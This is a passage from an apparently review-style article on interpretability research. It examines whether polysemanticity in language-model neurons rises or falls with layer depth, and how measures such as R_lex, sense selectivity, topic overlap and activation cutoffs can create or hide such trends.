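The annotator is right if features can only be words, topics and other things already in the text. But a person who reads the apple sentence can also recognise that "an" is likely to come next. If this counts as a property of the input, the neuron has a single feature and may be monosemantic on both sides. It also differs in practice from a neuron that responds to both "social security" and "prime factors", where later layers need information from other neurons to distinguish the two phrases. Later layers don't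 need to distinguish the kinds of passage that activate the "an" neuron, because the same word is likely to come next in all of them.

To show harmful mixing in the "an" neuron, researchers would need to find passages where it activates but "an" would make no sense. The best place to look is among its weaker activations, where "an" was often not the model's top prediction and the relationship between activation and prediction was noisy. Some of the noise could come from other features, but it could also arise because the model seldom makes "an" its top prediction. The word occurred about 12,000 times in the text and was the top prediction only about 1,500 times.

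Miller and Neo found that neuron 1921 in layer 28 has a high dot product with "though", but its activation was a poor guide to whether "though" was the top prediction because the neuron also raises "however". The two words have similar meanings, so the neuron is better described as faceted on its output side. Miller and Neo then searched for neurons that each had an especially strong and exclusive link to one token. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly related to how often the model predicted the token. This kind of search is good for finding single-purpose neurons but can't show how common they are.

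### Attention heads that activate the same neuron

If many kinds of passages call for the same word, different attention heads could detect them and activate the same neuron. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for this in GPT-2 and Pythia. They call a neuron a next-token neuron if its value has a high dot product with some token's vector. They took the 40 neurons with the highest dot products from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

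They ran 10,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. For each text, they calculated the dot product of every attention head's output with the neuron's input weights. They called a head active if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average.

The clearest example is a neuron in layer 31 that makes "number" more likely as the next token. One attention head that contributes to it is active in phrases such as "peaked at number one", and another is active before "number" in "passport number" or "mobile number". Similarly, a head that contributes to a neuron for "as" is active in phrases such as "as early as" but not in "such as". Because these contexts differ in meaning, a researcher who studied only the inputs could reasonably describe such a neuron as polysemantic, even though it promotes the same word in each case.

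To test this more widely, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict its activity on ten new texts. They scored GPT-4 by averaging how often it was right when it predicted that the head was active and how often it was right when it predicted that the head wasn't. Guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.575 for next-token neurons in GPT-2 Large and 0.558 for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Both scores are close to 0.5, so most heads don't have a role as clear as the two for "number". The difference between the scores was statistically significant but very small, so it gives little reason to think that next-token neurons collect more distinct contexts than other late neurons do.

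Removing a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more in texts where the head was active. This supports the idea that the heads work through these neurons. But the drop was small, perhaps because other heads detect the same contexts.

Neo and colleagues also found that, for most tokens, the neuron with the highest dot product with the token was in one of the later layers. Larger weights in those layers could partly explain this, since doubling a value's length without changing its direction doubles its dot product with every token. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs are largest near the end of the model, so late values may be longer. The test for prediction neurons by Gurnee and colleagues avoids this problem by using the cosine between the vectors, which doesn't depend on their length.

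### How typical these neurons are

Most late neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia aren't prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues report that nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer of the Phi models are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, five to eight times the densities in GPT-2. Only about 2% to 3% of GPT-2's neurons would therefore be prediction neurons, and 3% to 5% suppression neurons. The "an" neuron shows that a late neuron can be mixed on one side and not on the other, but one neuron can't represent the whole layer.

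Some other late neurons affect the prediction without favouring particular tokens. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer (neuron 945 in layer 23) that has very large weights but almost no direct effect on the scores, because it writes in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero. Its output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final layer normalisation divides everything in it by a larger number, which shrinks the scores. For example, if there are only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The neuron can therefore make the prediction less certain while leaving the order of the tokens mostly unchanged.

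Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, studies such neurons further and identifies another type that also affects confidence, token frequency neurons. An entropy neuron may have one purpose that a list of the tokens it raises can't show. The list would look meaningless, and a researcher might conclude from it that the neuron is polysemantic or useless.

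Comparisons between models suggest that neurons with clear output roles don't respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Gurnee and colleagues found that just over 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, meaning they had close matches in models with different starting weights. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

If a neuron combined features by accident, a model with different starting weights would be unlikely to combine the same ones. A universal late neuron therefore probably activates for a common reason in all its contexts, even if they look unrelated. It could still respond to rare features that differ between models, because these would hardly affect the correlation between its activations and those of its counterparts in other models. Nearly 99% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium aren't universal, so the features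 they combine could be arbitrary.

Training seems to add neurons of this kind mainly in later layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models during training and reports that universal neurons appear early in training and then become more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them remained universal at later points in training. Removing them significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions, though not because they raise or lower the probability of one group of tokens.

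### Themes in the last layer of T5

*Interpreting Transformers through Activation Sparsity*, a student project at Stanford by Smalling and Saberi, offers minor evidence on both sides. They studied a T5 model with 220 million parameters that others had fine-tuned to answer questions. For each neuron in the decoder, the part of T5 that generates the answer, they collected the tokens that the model generated when the neuron was among the ten most active in its layer. They then asked GPT-3.5 whether the tokens in each list shared any themes.

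The last decoder layer had the largest share of neurons with themes of any layer the students tried. They examined 298 neurons there that were among the top ten between 1% and 2% of the time, and GPT-3.5 found themes for 117 of them, or 39%. But the students report that these neurons were "almost always polysemantic". One neuron's themes were immunology, photosynthesis and chloroplasts, and another's were German geography and historical figures.

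The lists contain tokens that the model wrote, so they are closer to the model's output than lists of activating passages would be. They suggest that late neurons can be readable and still mix several themes, even in the tokens that come next. However, a neuron may be active when the model writes a token without having raised that token's score, and the students didn't check the output weights.

The instructions may also have encouraged GPT-3.5 to find several themes, because they asked for up to three and gave an example of a good answer that combined Italian food with infrastructure. The students didn't report how often GPT-3.5 found themes in random lists or systematically compare its answers with human judgements. They themselves recommend a more robust comparison of layers.

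### Circuits made of neurons

Whether a neuron's input or output side matters more depends on what researchers want to explain. When Arora and colleagues traced how a model produces a particular answer, they looked for neurons that affected it. A late neuron that makes "an" more likely would be useful in such an explanation even if it activates in many different contexts, because it has the same effect on the answer in all of them. An early neuron that responds to many unrelated phrases is harder to use, because a researcher also has to find out which phrase was present.

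## How a polysemanticity measure can create or hide a depth trend

A neuron that activates on both "savings bank" and "river bank" responds to one word with two meanings. Researchers will count one feature if they group the neuron's activating texts by word, but two if they group them by meaning. Early neurons often detect words, while later neurons more often detect meanings, so the choice of grouping can produce a depth trend by itself.

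Take two invented neurons. The early one activates on "bank" in both senses, and the late one activates on any term for a financial institution:

| Neuron | Activates on | Features, grouped by word | Features, grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | "bank" (money), "bank" (river) | 1 | 2 |
| Late | "bank" (money), "lender", "insurer" | 3 | 1 |

Polysemanticity can seem to rise with depth when a measure groups the inputs that activate a neuron by word, and to fall when it groups them by meaning, even though each neuron detects a single property that a person could recognise.

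### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap in neuron activity comes from shared words and how much from shared meanings. They chose 407 English nouns and verbs, each with two quite different senses, from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of every content word. They then paired sentences so that the two target words shared their form, their meaning, both or neither.

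For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the target word. They compared the two lists of activations mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here is an example with invented similarities:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Different word | 0.40 | 0.30 |

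The lexical contribution ratio, R_lex, compares the two mixed cases:

R_lex = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

S_word is the similarity when only the word is the same, S_meaning when only the meaning is the same, S_both when both are the same, and S_neither when neither is. In the example, R_lex is (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.5.

Sharing a word adds 0.30 to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds 0.10, so word form accounts for three quarters of the combined 0.40, not half, even though R_lex is 0.5. If the two effects add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa found they roughly do, word form's share is (1 + R_lex)/2. A ratio of 0 means word and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means meaning contributes nothing.

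The same word used with different meanings produced more overlap than synonyms did in all nine models tested, which have 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

### The ratio at different depths

In GPT-2, R_lex falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Word form therefore accounts for about 87% of the combined effect at the start and 65% at the end. The curve isn't smooth, and other models have different ones. This table uses the nearest layer for which Ait Hou and Hwa report a value:

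| Model | First layer | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

In the two larger models, most of the fall happens in the first quarter of the layers. In ELECTRA, the ratio rises again in the second half, more than doubling. ELECTRA is trained to detect words that another model has replaced, so its last layers may need information about the exact word.

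The high values at the start are partly due to model architecture. Pythia's first MLP can't use earlier tokens, so two uses of "bank" always produce identical activations there. GPT-2's first MLP can use earlier tokens, but its ratio of 0.735 is only slightly higher than the 0.713 that Ait Hou and Hwa calculated from the token vectors before any layer had processed them.

The level of the ratio also depends on the text. When the experiment was repeated with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, GPT-2's ratio still fell, from 0.98 to 0.57, but the final value was twice as high as in the original experiment.

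R_lex compares two sources of overlap but doesn't measure total overlap. The cosine similarities follow a U shape, high in early layers, lowest in the middle and somewhat higher again at the end. Even pairs that share neither word nor meaning follow this pattern, so measuring polysemanticity by their overlap would suggest that polysemanticity rises again in late layers. But a single neuron that is always active can cause such overlap. For example, if two words have activations (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.92, although they share only the first neuron, which doesn't distinguish them.

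In the same experiment, the average difference in activation between two sentences, taken over the neurons active in both, rises steadily with depth because activations get larger. Another measure compares which neurons are active, but it counts a neuron as active if the size of its activation is above the median for that sentence. Half of the neurons in every layer are then active by definition, so this measure can't show whether words activate fewer neurons in some layers than in others.

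### Sense-blind and sense-selective neurons

To see which neurons distinguish meanings, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a sense selectivity index for each neuron and word:

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations for the two senses, and σ is the typical variation within a sense. They call a neuron sense-selective if its index is above 2. They call it sense-blind if the index is below 0.5 and the neuron's activation is above the median. A neuron with averages of 4 for the money sense and 1 for the river sense, and a variation of 1, has an index of 3 and is sense-selective.

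Fewer than 1% of the neurons in each GPT-2 layer are sense-selective, and the share changes little with depth, from 0.88% in the first layer to 0.72% in the last. R_lex falls by more than half over the same layers. The shift from word form to meaning must therefore come largely from small differences in many neurons, which a count of strongly selective neurons misses.

The index can also be high for reasons unrelated to meaning. In Pythia-1B, the first layer has the largest share of sense-selective neurons, at 1.80%. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute this to the model's larger MLP, but that layer can't distinguish between senses of the same token. Some of its neurons may instead respond differently to "plant" and "plants", since one sense can occur more often in the plural. Small samples could also contribute, because each sense has only about ten sentences on average.

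"Sense-blind" describes neurons individually, so a group of sense-blind neurons may still distinguish senses. In a test with 20 ambiguous nouns, a classifier that used only GPT-2's sense-blind neurons identified the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for one that used the most selective neurons. Some of that accuracy could come from one sense being more common than the others.

Removing neurons gave mixed evidence that the distinction matters to the model. For 53 words, Ait Hou and Hwa removed groups of 142 neurons from GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the neurons selective for a word's second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. For neurons selective for the first sense, the increase was 0.55. But removing random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64,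 so the 0.55 increase may be noise.

### How much this changes the depth trend

A measure that treats the two senses of "bank" as unrelated features overstates polysemanticity. The fall in R_lex suggests that the overstatement is greatest in the early layers, where the model represents the word but hasn't yet determined its meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa tried to correct for this. For each word, they found the 50 neurons that responded to it most consistently and specifically, and lowered those neurons' polysemanticity scores. In GPT-2, 6.5% of the neurons originally flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 were no longer classified that way after the correction, compared with an average of 10.4% over all layers.

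A correction of this size could shrink a depth trend but would rarely reverse a large one. Suppose 60% of early neurons and 50% of late ones look polysemantic. Reclassifying a tenth of those early neurons as monosemantic, and none of the late ones, would lower the early figure to 54%, still above the late figure.

The true correction may be larger, because 50 neurons per word is a cautious limit. The corrected scores are also hard to use as evidence about depth. The amount subtracted from a neuron's score is R_lex times the average score of its layer, and R_lex is two and a half times as large in GPT-2's first layer as in its last. The correction would therefore differ by that factor even if all layers had the same average score, so any flattening of the trend would come partly from the formula.

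Ait Hou and Hwa also report a much higher figure: about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word. But they had collected many sentences for each ambiguous word, so shared words were far more common than in ordinary text. They stress that the figure applies only to ambiguous words.

Most of the evidence for mixing in early layers doesn't depend on word senses. The phrases that share a neuron in Pythia, such as "prime factors" and "International Coven", often have no word in common. The annotators in the 2020 key-value experiment accepted a shared last word as one pattern, and the OPT study counted tokens. Methods that group texts by meaning are more likely to treat different senses of one word as separate concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* clusters whole passages, so a neuron that only detects "bank" could get separate clusters for finance and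 rivers.

### Is a word-form neuron monosemantic?

If a feature is any property of the input that a person could recognise, then "the current word is *bank*" is a feature, and a neuron that detects exactly this is monosemantic. The neuron responds to both riverbanks and financial banks because English uses the same word for them, so its response is no evidence that the model had too few neurons to represent them separately.

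*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes a similar view. It defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts. Its example of a single-concept neuron activates whenever the word "blue" appears and otherwise stays close to zero. Changing the neuron's activation must also move the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

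This second condition makes "bank" a harder case. If the neuron raised the probability of both "loan" and "river" whenever it was active, it would detect one thing and promote two unrelated ones. It would have a single role in both its input and its output if it only signaled that the word was present and later layers used the context to choose a meaning.

A sense-blind neuron can still be polysemantic. It could respond equally to both senses of "bank" and also activate on "prime factors". Ait Hou and Hwa found a feature in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 that responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of their inputs. They describe it as encoding word form, but a feature that responds to so many words can't identify any one of them. It might detect something very general, such as a grammatical role, or it might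 respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

### Overlap between topics

Other recent papers take a short list of topics and test whether the same neurons are active for several of them. A neuron that detects commas would be active for every topic, so it would seem extremely polysemantic even though it detects only one feature. If early layers contain more such neurons, overlap between topics will fall with depth even if polysemanticity stays the same.

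*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares the 500 most active neurons for different subjects at four depths. In layer 5, these sets of neurons overlap heavily for nearly all pairs of subjects. The overlap is lower in layers 15 and 25, where similar subjects share more neurons than dissimilar ones, and higher again in layer 35. The paper attributes the early overlap to representations that all subjects share, which is a better explanation than polysemanticity because texts on any two subjects share punctuation and common words. Late neurons that help predict common words could explain the second rise.

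*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the top 30% for more than one category of text, and finds that over 60% of GPT-2's top neurons are the same for positive and negative film reviews. Two random selections would overlap by only 30%, but some of the extra overlap may arise because positive and negative reviews use much the same vocabulary. The neurons in this experiment are coordinates of the hidden state between layers, and a few of these coordinates tend to have very large values on all text.

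They also plotted the activations for each category separately. The categories overlapped substantially in GPT-2's early layers and became distinct from layers 5 and 6 onwards. They seem to have used a version of GPT-2 that was fine-tuned for these classification tasks, which would train the later layers to separate the categories. So the curve is weak evidence of how an ordinary language model mixes features, and it doesn't concern MLP neurons.

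Researchers can also count specialised neurons. In Llama-3.1, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds few language-specific neurons in early layers and many in later ones, for all 21 languages tested. These later neurons may detect text in a language or help the model write it, since the language of the upcoming output also becomes visible in the final layers. As with Pythia's context neurons, counting these neurons doesn't show how polysemantic the other neurons are, and a neuron specific to French could still respond to several unrelated things in French text.

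### Cutoffs and the size of activations

One small experiment suggests the opposite trend, with more mixing in later layers. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained an eight-layer model on 37 novels, most of them from the nineteenth century, and looked for features related to 11 concepts, such as marriage, class and duty. They studied sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For each feature, they calculated

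polarity = (AP₁ − AP₂) / AP₁

AP₁ measures how well the feature distinguishes prompts with its best concept from other prompts, and AP₂ measures the same for its second-best concept. If AP₁ is 0.30 and AP₂ is 0.24, the polarity is 0.2. A low polarity means the feature responds almost equally well to two concepts.

| Layer | Features that met the criteria | Average polarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.13 |
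| 2 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 62 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 105 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 142 | 0.23 |

Polarity falls after layer 2, which would mean more mixing. It rises overall if we start from layer 1, but four features are too few for a reliable average.

Features had to exceed the same activation cutoff, 5.0, in every layer. Activations probably grow with depth in this model. Between layers 2 and 8, the autoencoders' squared error grew more than eightfold, while they reproduced the direction of the activations about equally well. If so, weaker features can pass the cutoff in late layers when similar ones would fail it in early layers. Mahran and Simbeck also gave the later autoencoders more features because they expected later layers to be more entangled.

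The concepts also overlap. Mahran and Simbeck labelled the prompt "His wife" with marriage, female and male, so a feature that detects only the word "wife" would match several concepts well and have a low polarity.

### Counting descriptions

Language models that describe neurons can create a depth trend if they describe neurons less well in some layers. In the method of Liu and colleagues, an uncertain describer may produce more guesses, which can form more groups of conditions even if the neuron has one feature. Wrong descriptions also tend to differ in meaning, which raises PRISM's polysemanticity score. One of PRISM's authors rated six features by hand, and the ratings closely matched the automatic scores. This suggests that PRISM can detect when descriptions differ, but six features are too few to show whether it works equally well at all depths.

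The groups may also be nested. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues list three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for their institutions, and the names of towns anywhere. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so one description could cover all three.

Their choice of neurons may also bias the results. They took the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer they studied, which is 1.4% of a layer in Llama. These neurons respond to common things, and how much they differ from the rest of the layer may vary with depth. They studied no layer shallower than layer 5, so their nearly flat curves don't cover the first few layers, where token detectors are common.

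### A gradient that disappeared

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew a depth trend that they had reported in an earlier version of *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They studied a six-layer Mamba model, which carries a running state from one time step to the next instead of using attention. The model was trained on share prices and other financial data. It isn't a transformer language model, so the result is useful here only as a warning about methods.

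They measured how evenly each sparse autoencoder feature was active across rising, falling and sideways markets:

H = −Σᵣ pᵣ log pᵣ / log 3

pᵣ is the feature's share of activity in market type r. H is 0 if the feature is active in only one type and 1 if it is equally active in all three. They called a feature polysemantic if H was above 0.7 and monosemantic if it was below 0.3. The earlier version reported 251 polysemantic features in layer 1 and 66 monosemantic ones in layer 5.

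A cutoff like this can exaggerate a small change. A feature with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% has an H of 0.73 and counts as polysemantic, while one with shares of 75%, 15% and 10% has an H of 0.67 and doesn't. If every feature in one layer had the first set of shares and every feature in the next layer had the second, the proportion of polysemantic features would drop from 100% to 0%.

A more basic flaw in the original experiment was that its market labels came partly from the model's input data, and the model had been trained to predict them. When Roy and colleagues removed the overlapping inputs and the extra training task, the trend disappeared, and average H was between 0.94 and 0.97 in all six layers.

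They blame both the leaked labels and the cutoffs, but their new results suggest that the labels were mostly responsible. Even with the old cutoff, 64 to 68 of the 67 to 69 features in each layer now count as polysemantic. The cutoff therefore produces no trend once the other problems are fixed.

It is also doubtful that these features are polysemantic. A feature unrelated to market type would be about equally active in all three types and have an H close to 1. After the corrections, features from the trained model identified market types only slightly better than features from an untrained one, with F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.36. The flat curve may therefore show that the features are unrelated to market type, and each feature could still respond to a single thing.
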